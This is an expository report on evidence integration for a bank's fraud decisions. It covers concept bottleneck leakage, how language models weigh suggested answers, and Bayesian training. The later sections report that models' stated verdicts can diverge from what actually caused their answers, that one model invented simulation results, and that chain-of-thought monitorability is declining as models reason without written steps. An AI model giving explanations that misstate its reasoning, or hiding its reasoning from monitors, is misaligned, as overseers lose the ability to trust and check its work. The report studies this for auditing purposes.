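Joint training beats simple averaging only on VGG-Sound. Du and colleagues treat the linear classifier as a way for the inputs to interact, but a linear layer over two sets of features is a sum of one term per source. On VGG-Sound, an additive design with separately trained readers therefore beat plain joint training, while simple averaging did badly because its terms were not fitted together. Training a joint network to imitate the features of separately trained readers beat all three, with 53.5% accuracy.

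*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) compares joint and separate training at equal network size. On CREMA-D, which contains clips of actors expressing emotions, separately trained audio and video networks reached 71.1% accuracy. Plain joint training reached 56.7%, and the best of six methods for balancing the inputs reached 65.0%. Networks that exchanged information between the inputs at earlier layers reached at most 58.9%. Separate training was also more accurate on a set of tweets labelled for sarcasm when at least six networks were used. The sarcasm result does not show that a system can recognise sarcasm without interactions between inputs, because the joint networks in that test also ended in a linear layer and so were additive too.

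Joint training won on two datasets, though neither is good evidence for interaction:

- On MOSEI, a set of video clips labelled as positive or negative, three jointly trained networks scored 80.0%, compared with 77.2% for one separate network each for text, audio and video. But three text networks scored 80.7%, so the separate design had mainly given too much weight to audio and video. On a seven-class version of the task, separate training led by 47.2% to 46.0%.
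- In Hateful Memes, a caption and a picture can be harmless separately and hateful together. The joint network scored 72.4%, and a text-only network scored 71.3%. Burenko and Vetrov doubt that the joint network learned from both inputs. If it ended in a linear layer like their others, it could not have represented the interaction.

### Language models reading together and separately

Language models can also do worse when they see everything at once, even with no further training. *Describe, Don't Decide* (Wu and Latecki, 2026) tested eight open models on whether two objects in a photograph had the same colour or material. The models often answered wrongly even though they could describe each object correctly. Asking about one object at a time and comparing the two descriptions by a fixed rule gave the right answer to 66.3% of the questions the models had got wrong. Using the comparison wherever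 possible raised average accuracy on 957 questions from 72.4% to 83.2%.

A sum cannot reproduce some rules, such as whether two things match. This system avoids the problem because its readers output a colour instead of a weight, and its rule compares the two colours. A reviewer can still check each step. However, the designer has to know in advance which property matters. For 287 of the 957 questions, the system also could not pick out two objects and kept the model's direct answer.

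Giving the descriptions back to the models helped less when the image was still present. When a description contradicted a model's direct answer, the model followed the description 78.7% of the time. Without the image, models followed their descriptions in 99.7% of all cases.

Wu ran a comparison closer to the bank's problem. A language model read records of conversations about business deals and chose the reasons for each deal's outcome from a fixed list. It read either all the records in one prompt or one record at a time, with the earlier records as context. In the table, precision is the share of the model's chosen reasons that were correct, recall is the share of the correct reasons that it found, and the case score balances the two for each deal.

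| Method | Precision | Recall | Average case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records together | 0.645 | 0.607 | 0.614 |
| Each record separately | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.587 |
| Each record separately, with a fallback | 0.772 | 0.554 | 0.614 |

Reading the sources separately produced fewer false claims but missed more reasons. With a fallback that adds the most common reason among past deals with a similar number of records, the case scores were equal.

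All these figures come from 33 deals, and Wu says the sample is too small to rank the methods. A difference of 0.05 in the case score corresponds to about two deals. Wu did not test joint reading with the same fallback. The separate readings also went through the hand-set voting rule that Wu criticises, so a better rule might have recovered some of the missed reasons. The test also excluded deals whose reason nobody could determine, where the ability to give no answer should help most.

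Wu's second study predicted whether open deals would succeed. A small neural network summarised the sequence of records, and a model built from decision trees used this summary and other features to predict the outcome and its timing. This combination scored 0.921 on a ranking measure where random guessing scores 0.185, and a baseline of hand-made features scored 0.805. The difference does not measure the effect of separating sources, because the combined system had 81 features and the baseline about 18. Both also used two features that might reveal the outcome: a sales stage updated by staff and the language model's judgment of the reason. A version without either feature scored 0.833. A single neural network trained to do the whole task scored 0.316, but it lacked many of the features the combined system had.

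### Measuring the loss on a given task

The bank can measure the cost of separation on its own data before it chooses a design:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes and all sources present, and set some aside for testing. Choose a measure that reflects the decision, such as the Brier score or the cost of wrongly held and wrongly released payments.
2. Score the base rate alone, then the best reader for each source alone.
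3. Train the readers separately and fit the combination rule on cases that the readers have not seen. Call the resulting score S.
4. Train the strongest available joint model on the same data. Call its score J.
5. Project the joint model onto its closest additive version, recalibrate it, and call its score P.

If higher scores are better, the gap between the designs splits into two parts:

J − S = (J − P) + (P − S)

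J − P is the joint model's gain from interactions between sources, and P − S is its gain from reading or weighting the sources better. In the Twitter sentiment task, with the linear model in place of separate readers, the 4.8-point gap between J and S consists of 0.2 points from interactions and 4.6 from better reading or weighting. A bank with that result should improve its readers and keep adding their outputs together.

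If J − P is large, the bank can give the interacting sources to one reader, or have the readers report facts that a rule can compare. If J is lower than S, the joint model may be under-using an input, which the bank can check by freezing and testing each part, as Du and colleagues did. A small J − P shows only that this model gained little from interactions, so the bank should also test cases where it expects an interaction, such as messages about stolen phones, which may be too rare to affect the average.

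With three sources, the projection adds three averages and subtracts twice the overall average. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the bank would have to sample them. Some combinations will be unrealistic, such as a new customer's history paired with a device record going back ten years, and the model's scores for these may mean little. If a supplier's model returns answers but no scores, the bank can still swap inputs between cases, but this does not separate the two parts of the gap.

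The number of test cases limits how small a loss of accuracy the bank can detect. If two fraud detection designs classify 20% of payments differently, the measured difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points with 33 test cases and about 2 points with 2,000.

Keeping sources separate may still be worth a measurable loss of accuracy. Wu recommends reading sources separately when their number varies, their reliability differs enough to change decisions, someone must be able to trace each conclusion, and a wrong answer is worse than no answer. When there are only a few similar sources and nobody disputes the results, Wu considers it better to read them together.

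## When human-readable intermediate steps carry hidden information

When a reader reports a named fact, such as an object's colour, instead of a weight of evidence, a reviewer can compare the report with the source. This check is useful only if the value contains exactly what its name suggests, but in systems trained from data it often contains more.

### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept model turns the input, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak". An answer model then predicts the species from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no concepts, and on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint.

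Suppose the model scores a flaw in the image as a bone spur. A radiologist notices and overwrites the score, the answer model recalculates, and the predicted severity of the arthritis changes. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

They compared three ways of training the two stages, along with an ordinary network that had no concepts:

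| Training | What the answer model learns from | Error in bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished concept model | 24.3% |
| Joint | Scores from a concept model that is still learning | 19.9% |
| No concepts | – | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises a single total:

total loss = answer loss + λ × concept loss

In joint training, the number λ sets the weight given to accurate concepts relative to accurate answers. Joint training predicts species better because it can adjust the concept scores to suit the answer, but this can make correcting those scores less useful. On the X-rays, the independent model was the most accurate once all ten concepts had their true values, because its answer model had learned from true values. When λ was 0.01, entering the true values made a joint model slightly worse.

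### How a score becomes a code

Leakage is information in a concept score that the concept's true value does not contain. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species, and 60% of the birds in each have a curved beak. Knowing the true shape of the beak is then no help. On blurred photographs, the concept model gives "curved beak" a score of 0.62 for every bird of species A and 0.58 for every bird of species B. The answer model calculates

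log-odds of species A = 200 × (score − 0.60)

A score of 0.62 gives log-odds of +4, or a 98% probability of species A, while a score of 0.58 gives −4, or 2%. The model identifies every bird correctly using a concept irrelevant to the question.

A reviewer would probably not notice. Both scores mean "probably curved", and both are within 0.02 of the true frequency, so the concept would pass most calibration checks. The problem appears when someone looks at the beak and corrects the score. Entering 1 for "curved" moves the log-odds to +80 whichever species the bird belongs to, and entering 0 moves them to −120.

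The score has one bit of mutual information with the species, while the true concept has none. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) calls this concepts-task leakage. When a score carries extra information about other concepts, the paper calls it interconcept leakage.

Joint training encourages such codes, because any information in a score that improves the answer lowers the total loss. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with only one concept each. Depending on the concept, the joint models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50, while predictions from the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so one concept score did almost as well as ten. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to those of predictions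 from the true value.

Separate training reduces the incentive for leakage but does not always prevent it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a concept model to score handwritten digits for "is a 4" and "is a 5", using images that contained neither digit. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their true values could not help to tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the two scores still told odd from even correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores reflected how closely each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which reveals something about which digit it is.

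Rounding each score to yes or no would remove the code in the beak example, but a pattern of many yes-or-no values can also be a code, as happened with the bird photographs. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the input. This challenges the argument in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* that models with separately trained yes-or-no concepts by definition cannot leak.

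### The audit of bird images

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues examined where these models get their accuracy on the bird photographs, the field's standard test (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*). They trained classifiers on the concept labels that people had given each photograph, and the best one identified the species 37.5% of the time. A jointly trained concept bottleneck model reached 72.6%. A concept embedding model, which displays one score per concept but passes a longer list of numbers for each concept to its answer model, reached 76.9%.

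The 37.5% is only an approximate ceiling, because just one online worker labelled each photograph and an image can show gradations that yes-or-no labels omit. But the gap is large enough to need an explanation, and the labels used for training partly explain it. Koh and colleagues had replaced each photograph's labels with a majority vote for its species, so all photographs of a species had the same 112 labels. These agree with the original labels in only about 82% of cases. Mismatches often occur because the feature is hidden in the photograph or varies within the species.

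A model whose labels exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% on concept accuracy. The two audited models scored about 95%, which suggests that they identified the species and output its typical features, whether or not these were visible. If so, the 112 labels together encode the species, and rounding the scores to yes or no removes little of that information. When the joint model's scores were rounded, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting species from them fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

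The concept embedding model also used information outside its displayed scores. A simple classifier reached only 69.7% accuracy from those scores, compared with the model's 76.9%. When the researchers retrained the model on the labels for individual photographs, the gap widened, with 52.2% for the classifier and 67.5% for the model. A classifier given the undisplayed numbers matched the model's accuracy, so those numbers contained the missing information.

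Saralajew and colleagues then limited how much of the image could influence each concept score. They trained these models only to predict concepts, and again measured how well a simple classifier could recover the species from the scores:

| Image area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Recoverable species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
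| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the scores revealed about as much about the species as the workers' labels did. The fall from 72% to 43% does not measure leakage alone, because small patches also make some real features harder to recognise and the networks differ in other ways. The effect of joint training is clearer. Adding it to the model with 33-pixel patches raised recoverable species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

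The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. But blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

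The model with 33-pixel patches responded more strongly, but often to the wrong part of the bird. Its strongest response was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because it used the head to infer the rest of the bird. Training on the labels for individual photographs changed these figures to 59% and 46%. The audit did not test corrections directly, but a person who corrects a wing's score by looking at the wing is not looking at the evidence that produced the score.

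### The case for allowing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. If the list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. The missing information has to reach the answer some other way, or the model will be too inaccurate to use.

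Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model, whose answer model received 500 unnamed numbers as well as the 22 concept scores, reached 73.3%.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model, where "extra" stands for the unnamed numbers, they are:

- Sufficiency: I(answer; extra | concepts) ≈ I(answer; input | concepts). The unnamed numbers contain everything in the input that bears on the answer and that the concept list misses.
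- Localisation: I(answer; score i | extra, other scores) ≈ I(answer; concept i | other concepts). What a concept contributes to the answer is in its own score, which is the number that a correction overwrites.

Training encourages this by penalizing wrong answers the model gives after all the named concepts have been set to their true values. With a strong penalty, correcting concepts raised the hybrid model's accuracy. Without it, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections or became worse.

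The hybrid model also seemed to use the named concepts much as the independent model did. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights in its answer model matched those in the independent model, compared with 4.45 between two training runs of the independent model. But this comparison ignores the smaller weights on the 500 unnamed numbers, which together probably account for most of the 26-point gain. An auditor could see how the named concepts affected the answer but not what the remaining evidence was. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that if the list of named concepts is incomplete, every model's explanation is partial, and a partial explanation is still useful.

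### Harmful partial corrections

A person who uses such a model will usually correct only a few concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They proved that correcting a concept can do harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

Their proof uses a case like the following. The true answer is 1 point if a named concept is present, plus 3 points if a hidden factor is present. The model stores the hidden factor indirectly, as a number Z that is 1 if the factor differs from the concept score and 0 if they match. The answer model recovers the factor by comparing Z with the score. Suppose both the concept and the factor are present, so the true answer is 4, but the model has wrongly scored the concept as 0:

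| | Concept score | Z | Recovered factor | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After correction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The correction is right, but it increases the error from 1 to 3 because Z still depends on the old score. The theorem shows that the harm can be arbitrarily large, but only by making the hidden factor worth more and more points, so it doesn't estimate how much harm to expect.

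Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the June paper's penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. They then added a second penalty, which applies during training whenever one more correction increases the loss. This reduced the share of such orders to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. Corrections did more harm when the concept list left out more of the relevant information, which is also when the case for allowing leakage is strongest.

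The 91.2% figure includes any increase in average loss, however small. The largest increase for each model averaged 0.0054, and the second penalty cut this to 0.0004. Models trained without either penalty had an average increase of 0.0198 after all 50 corrections. However, these are averages over many photographs, so they could hide larger errors for individual photographs.

Much of the June paper's argument still holds. Verghese and colleagues accept that concept lists are usually incomplete and that leakage can improve accuracy. Their results also confirm that the June paper's penalty makes a full set of corrections helpful. They say their theorem shows that the two conditions do not make leakage benign. But Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that no property of the concept scores alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the answer model matters too. The theorem therefore contradicts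 the label "benign" more than it contradicts what the June paper claims.

The papers' main practical disagreement is over the evidence needed to call a model correctable. The June paper relied on accuracy rising as people correct more concepts. The October results show that a model trained in the recommended way can still get worse partway through the corrections. However, the October paper measured loss rather than accuracy, and loss can rise when a model merely becomes less confident in a right answer. For a bank whose investigators correct one or two values per case, the October test is closer to actual use.

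One possible remedy is to update the hidden numbers after each correction. In the example above, recalculating Z from the corrected score gives 0, which leads to the correct answer, 4. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) propose a model that learns how its hidden numbers vary with the named concepts and adjusts them when someone makes a correction. They report better accuracy when the concept list is incomplete, and corrections remain effective.

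### Testing named variables

The same problem can affect any system with named intermediate values, including a Bayesian network with hidden variables fitted to data or a set of factors scored by a language model. Suppose the bank trained its message reader partly on fraud outcomes, and the reader outputs a score for "customer under pressure". The score might also reflect the customer's writing style or the time of day. The bank's table would then attribute all this evidence to pressure, even though every sum in the table was correct.

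Separate readers limit the damage. A reader that receives only the message cannot encode the contents of the device record, except where the message itself gives clues to them. Within one source, though, a name does not restrict what a score contains, so the bank has to test it:

1. Have people label the named values in a sample of cases, and train a simple model to predict the outcome from those labels. If the full system is much more accurate, its scores contain more than the labels do, or it uses other information.
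2. Try to reproduce the system's decisions from the displayed values alone. A shortfall suggests that some information is bypassing them.
3. Round the values to yes or no and refit the combination rule. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial tasks whose concepts were useless by design. Accuracy was high with the original scores but fell to about 50% after rounding. A small fall does not rule out leakage, because many yes-or-no values can still form a barcode.
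4. Remove the evidence for one value, such as the sentence in which the customer describes being pressured, and check that its score falls. Then remove an unrelated sentence of similar length, which should have much less effect.
5. Enter true values one at a time, in several orders, and record the error after each step for individual cases as well as on average. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) replaced the concept estimates of AI agents in a cooking game with true values. The agents did very slightly worse, which indicated some leakage.

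Measures of concept quality can mislead if the bank uses them alone. Panousis and Marcos (2026) point out in *Clarity* that when few concepts apply to each case, a model can achieve high concept accuracy by marking almost every concept absent. They recommend checking what share of the concepts marked present really are present. Direct measures of leakage can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of model, and the one with almost no measured leakage predicted its answers from the image instead of from its concepts. The second test in the list would detect this.

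## How language models weigh evidence on their own

Many developers put the transaction score, the customer's message and the device record into one prompt and have a language model write an explanation and a conclusion. They don't need separate readers or a combination rule, and nobody has to estimate a likelihood ratio or draw a graph. But the model then weighs the evidence internally, so an auditor has to find out whether the weighing follows Bayes' rule and whether the explanation shows how the model reached its conclusion.

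### A sum with a discounted prior

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how a suggested answer changes a model's own. They ran over ten million trials on twelve open-weight models, in eight domains that included arithmetic, logic puzzles, physics and genetics. In their opening example, the question is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. Before showing a suggestion, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each candidate answer. They then measured how the suggestion changed these probabilities, and describe the change by

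p(y | e) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

where q(y) is the model's probability for answer y before it sees the evidence e, p(y | e) is its probability afterwards, and ∝ means "in proportion to". The number w is the weight on the model's prior view. The term φ(y) is the push from the evidence, which is zero for every answer except the suggested one. Comparing 137 with 127 on the log-odds scale gives

final log-odds = w × prior log-odds + φ(137)

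This is the sum in the bank's table, except for the factor w. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, w is 1 and φ is the ordinary weight of evidence. That weight depends on which errors the source makes. If the calculator is right 90% of the time and 1% of its errors would be 137, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 900. If half of its errors would be 137, the ratio is only 18.

In the arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models, so every model gave its prior view too little weight. w was lower when the suggestion came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from the user (0.30 to 0.85). The equation is an approximation, because a suggestion also shifted the probabilities of other answers somewhat.

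A w of 0.4 would greatly affect the bank's decision. With a 1% prior and a high score, the log-odds would be 0.4 × (−4.60) + 3.00 = 1.16, which is a probability of 76% instead of 17%. However, Kawada and Kellis measured views the models formed themselves, not base rates stated in a prompt. In the count-once experiment described earlier, GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error and stayed too close to a stated prior.

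The equation also makes the order of reports matter. When a new report arrives, w discounts everything before it, including earlier reports. With w at 0.4, the result is 83% if the score comes before the customer's message and 94% if it comes after. Bayes' rule gives 38% in either order. In tests with two suggestions, the later one did weigh more, and a second suggestion that agreed with the first added less than the first had. Most models largely ignored an exact repeat, which is the right response to a copy. According to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, language models' predictions also change with the order of the examples in a prompt, which a Bayesian predictor's would not.

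### Why one trust setting is not enough

The prior view can still influence a model when w is low. Gemma 4 31B adopted 6.4% of ordinary wrong suggestions, but 65.4% of wrong suggestions that matched its own most common mistake. Two models that tend to make the same mistakes can therefore confirm each other's errors, even when one is supposed to check the other.

All nine models also adopted a wrong number more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote that they believed it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. Nothing in the prompt proved that a calculator was involved, so anyone who can write part of the prompt can claim the same authority for their own text.

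The effect of a suggestion also depends on how hard the problem is. A wrong suggestion close to the truth raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that the models almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 76% to 22% on problems that they usually solved alone. The bank therefore cannot set one level of trust for a source that suits every case.

### Adopting answers the model had rejected

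Kawada and Kellis gave each problem to a model in three separate conversations. The model had to solve the problem unaided in one, judge a suggested answer in another, and solve the problem with the suggestion in the prompt in the third. In the logic puzzles, it had to make a set of variables true or false so that every condition on a list held. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the list, but finding one that meets every condition may take a long search.

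Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the invalid assignments when they could write out their working, and the twelfth rejected 73%. When the same assignments came as suggestions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected, and Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid assignment, adopted them all.

The models rejected an answer and used it in separate conversations, so this result is less paradoxical than it sounds. The judging task with working also contained only invalid assignments, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have had a perfect score. But a separate test of individual conditions suggests that most of the models could check them. Eleven had a balanced accuracy of 67% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing.

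In the physics and molecular biology tasks, where the results were informative, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. Ten of the twelve models hardly checked anything while answering, typically writing no more than 33 tokens (word fragments) of working although they had room for 4,096. Gemma 4 31B, the exception, adopted 93% of wrong suggestions on circuits and gene sequences when it had to answer at once, 45% when it wrote relatively little working and 21% when it wrote the most. The bank therefore needs both a model that can check a source and a decision process that includes the check.

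### The stated verdict and the cause of the answer

To find out what causes an answer, Kawada and Kellis altered the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. In arithmetic, a suggested answer with the wrong last digit must be wrong, which gives a quick check. They could read from both models' internal states whether a suggestion passed this check. When they pushed Gemma's state in the direction that means "passed", the share of suggestions it adopted rose from 37% to 53%. The same push had almost no effect on Llama, so its answers did not depend on the result of the check, even though that result was at least as easy to read from its internal state.

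Another experiment separated what the model said about a suggestion from what it did with it. The researchers used a method called the J-lens, which estimates how an internal state affects the words a model produces later. This let them divide the state into a part linked to words the model could say and a remainder. They then replaced one part or the other with the corresponding part from runs in which the model had not adopted the suggestion. For Llama 3.1 8B on 60 problems, the results were:

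| Part of the state replaced | Adopted the suggestion | Called it correct before answering | Called it correct after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 58 | 29 |
| All of it | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Part linked to words | 28 | 58 | 29 |
| Remainder | 0 | 58 | 0 |

Replacing the part linked to words had no effect, while replacing the remainder had the full effect. The verdict before the answer was almost always "correct", regardless of what the model did next. The verdict after the answer followed the answer, even though the researchers had caused the change. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the part linked to words again had no effect, and replacing the remainder had 83% of the full effect.

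These are two small models giving short verdicts, and the clean split depends on the J-lens. Under a different method of dividing Llama's state, the interpretable part had 75% of the full effect. Researchers may therefore be able to find the cause of an answer even when the model's own account does not reveal it. For the bank, this means that a sentence such as "I disregarded the supplier's score" is not evidence that the score had no effect.

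### Comparison with an exact reasoner

Kawada and Kellis mostly studied answers given with little or no written reasoning. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models reason at length and compared them with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly.

One task was the game 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. No true probabilities exist for this game, so the program used the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. The task therefore tested whether the model's conclusions followed from its own estimates. The other task, ProteinWorld, used invented proteins that the models could not have seen in training. The prompt described eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, with all the relevant probabilities. The model chose experiments, received the results and gave a probability for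 each class.

Without reasoning, all five models tested did badly on both tasks. By the end, they gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than the exact program did. The program chose its own questions or experiments, so part of this gap came from the models choosing less informative ones.

The three models that supported reasoning came close to the exact probabilities in the simple version of ProteinWorld when they used it, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program's performance. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic. Reasoning also helped all three models in 20 Questions, and Gemma's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

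A harder version of ProteinWorld had no exact formula, so the probabilities required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one and set up the problem correctly. But it had no way to run it, and a reviewer reading its explanation would sometimes have found a sound method followed by invented simulation results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation, and its errors almost disappeared.

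ProteinWorld is easier than the bank's problem in one respect, because its prompt supplies every probability, while a bank that gives a model an email and a device record supplies none. Shao and colleagues found that the strongest models in their experiment were much less exact when the prompt no longer stated the error rates.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether a model's probabilities were consistent, for instance whether they summed to 1. When they asked for related probabilities in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were usually inconsistent. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. A bank that asks about stolen cards and account takeovers in separate conversations may therefore get probabilities that cannot both be right.

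### Stated probabilities and decisions

Even an accurate probability does not guarantee a matching decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, split the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

total loss = loss from acting on the stated probability + further loss from the action actually chosen

The first part compares the action that the stated probability implies with the best action. The second compares the action the model chose with the one its stated probability implies, so it is negative if the model chose better than its stated probability would suggest. The true probability determines the expected cost of every action. Suppose that wrongly holding a payment costs the bank 2 and wrongly releasing one costs 8, so it should hold any payment with a probability of fraud above 20%. If the true probability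 is 23%, holding costs 0.77 × 2 = 1.54 on average and releasing costs 0.23 × 8 = 1.84. Releasing the payment therefore loses 0.30, but the reason can differ:

| Stated probability | Decision | Loss from the probability | Loss from the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Release | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 23% | Release | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15% | Hold | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |

The last row is awkward for an auditor because the decision is right but the stated probability does not support it. The model may have used a different probability to decide.

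Sun and colleagues gave models a table of past cases and asked, in separate conversations, for a probability and a decision about a new case. On the simplest problems, several models that reasoned before answering, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made no errors. On harder problems, their errors came mainly from the probabilities. Some of these errors may reflect a different but reasonable assumption about how the features combine, because they shrank when the researchers scored the same answers under another rule.

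GPT-5.5 without reasoning had more trouble with the decisions. Even when the prompt stated the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time. With reasoning, it chose the matching action reliably. Applying a fixed threshold outside the model would remove this source of error with almost no overhead.

### Training models to update correctly

Developers can also train a model to imitate a Bayesian reasoner. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues used a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often fall back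 on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

Qiu and colleagues trained models on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. One reason to use these recommendations instead of the user's true choices is that the evidence in early rounds often does not determine the true choice, while the Bayesian recommendation is always the best guess from what the assistant has seen.

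*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared training Gemma 2 9B on Bayesian recommendations with training it on true choices. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact assistant 84% of the time, and the model trained on true choices 69% of the time. The untrained model's agreement was close to the one third expected from guessing. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either trained model.

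The researchers then tested whether the models used the beliefs readable from their internal states. They inserted a new belief, such as a strong preference for low prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model was right 77% of the time and the other trained model 52%, which is close to chance. Feeding each model's internal beliefs into the exact decision formula raised agreement from 84% to 86% for the Bayesian-trained model and from 69% to 78% for the other, so the other model evidently had useful information that it did not use.

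Sun and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on Qwen3-8B. They trained it separately on tables of past cases, weather reports and clinical notes, with four kinds of reward:

| Reward | Stated probabilities | Decisions made in a separate conversation | Decisions made after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | Better | Limited improvement | Better |
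| Good decisions | Little change | Better | Much smaller improvement |
| Both, on separate examples | Better | Better | Better |
| Accurate probability, then a matching decision | Better | Smaller improvement | Among the best |

Rewarding a model only for good decisions is the riskiest choice for an audit, because its decisions improve while its stated probabilities hardly change. The probability in the explanation then becomes a poorer guide to the decision. Models rewarded for both decisions and probabilities, on separate examples, were the least sensitive to how the question was asked.

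It is unclear how far these gains transfer. Qiu and colleagues concluded that models can apply the skill they learned to new domains. Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the internal workings of models trained only on the flight task. Sun and colleagues found improvements that carried over to costs the model had not seen in training and, in most cases, to problems with a third option of deferring the decision. But they trained and tested each model within one domain, so a bank could not assume that a model trained on weather reports would weigh fraud evidence any better.

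### The case for reading everything together

Reading sources together helps when they interact. A language model that reads the customer's message about a stolen phone alongside the device record can infer that the familiar phone now points to fraud. No designer has to foresee the combination, add an arrow to a graph or collect enough past cases to estimate a coefficient. The model can also use details that no database field would record, such as a customer's remark about being abroad next week. In Wu's small test on business deals, reading all the records together also found more of the correct reasons than reading them separately.

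Some systems, such as BED-LLM, fix large parts of the calculation outside the language model rather than rely on it to update its own probabilities. Filbry and colleagues argue that these restrictions may no longer be necessary, because modern reasoning models performed comparably when they did the full update themselves. However, the test did not show an improvement, and it did not involve conflicting documents or sources with a shared origin. Filbry and colleagues still recommend that the model keep an explicit list of its current probabilities, partly so that people can inspect it.

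### Reasoning that leaves no text

Written reasoning improves the updates in these experiments and gives a reviewer something to check. The reviewer's benefit depends on models needing to write their reasoning down, and that need is declining. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of how easily a monitor can follow what a model is doing. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

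Language models need to write out their working to solve hard problems, but newer models can solve harder problems without it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and estimates that, without written reasoning, the model completes tasks of probably 15 to 40 minutes half the time. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

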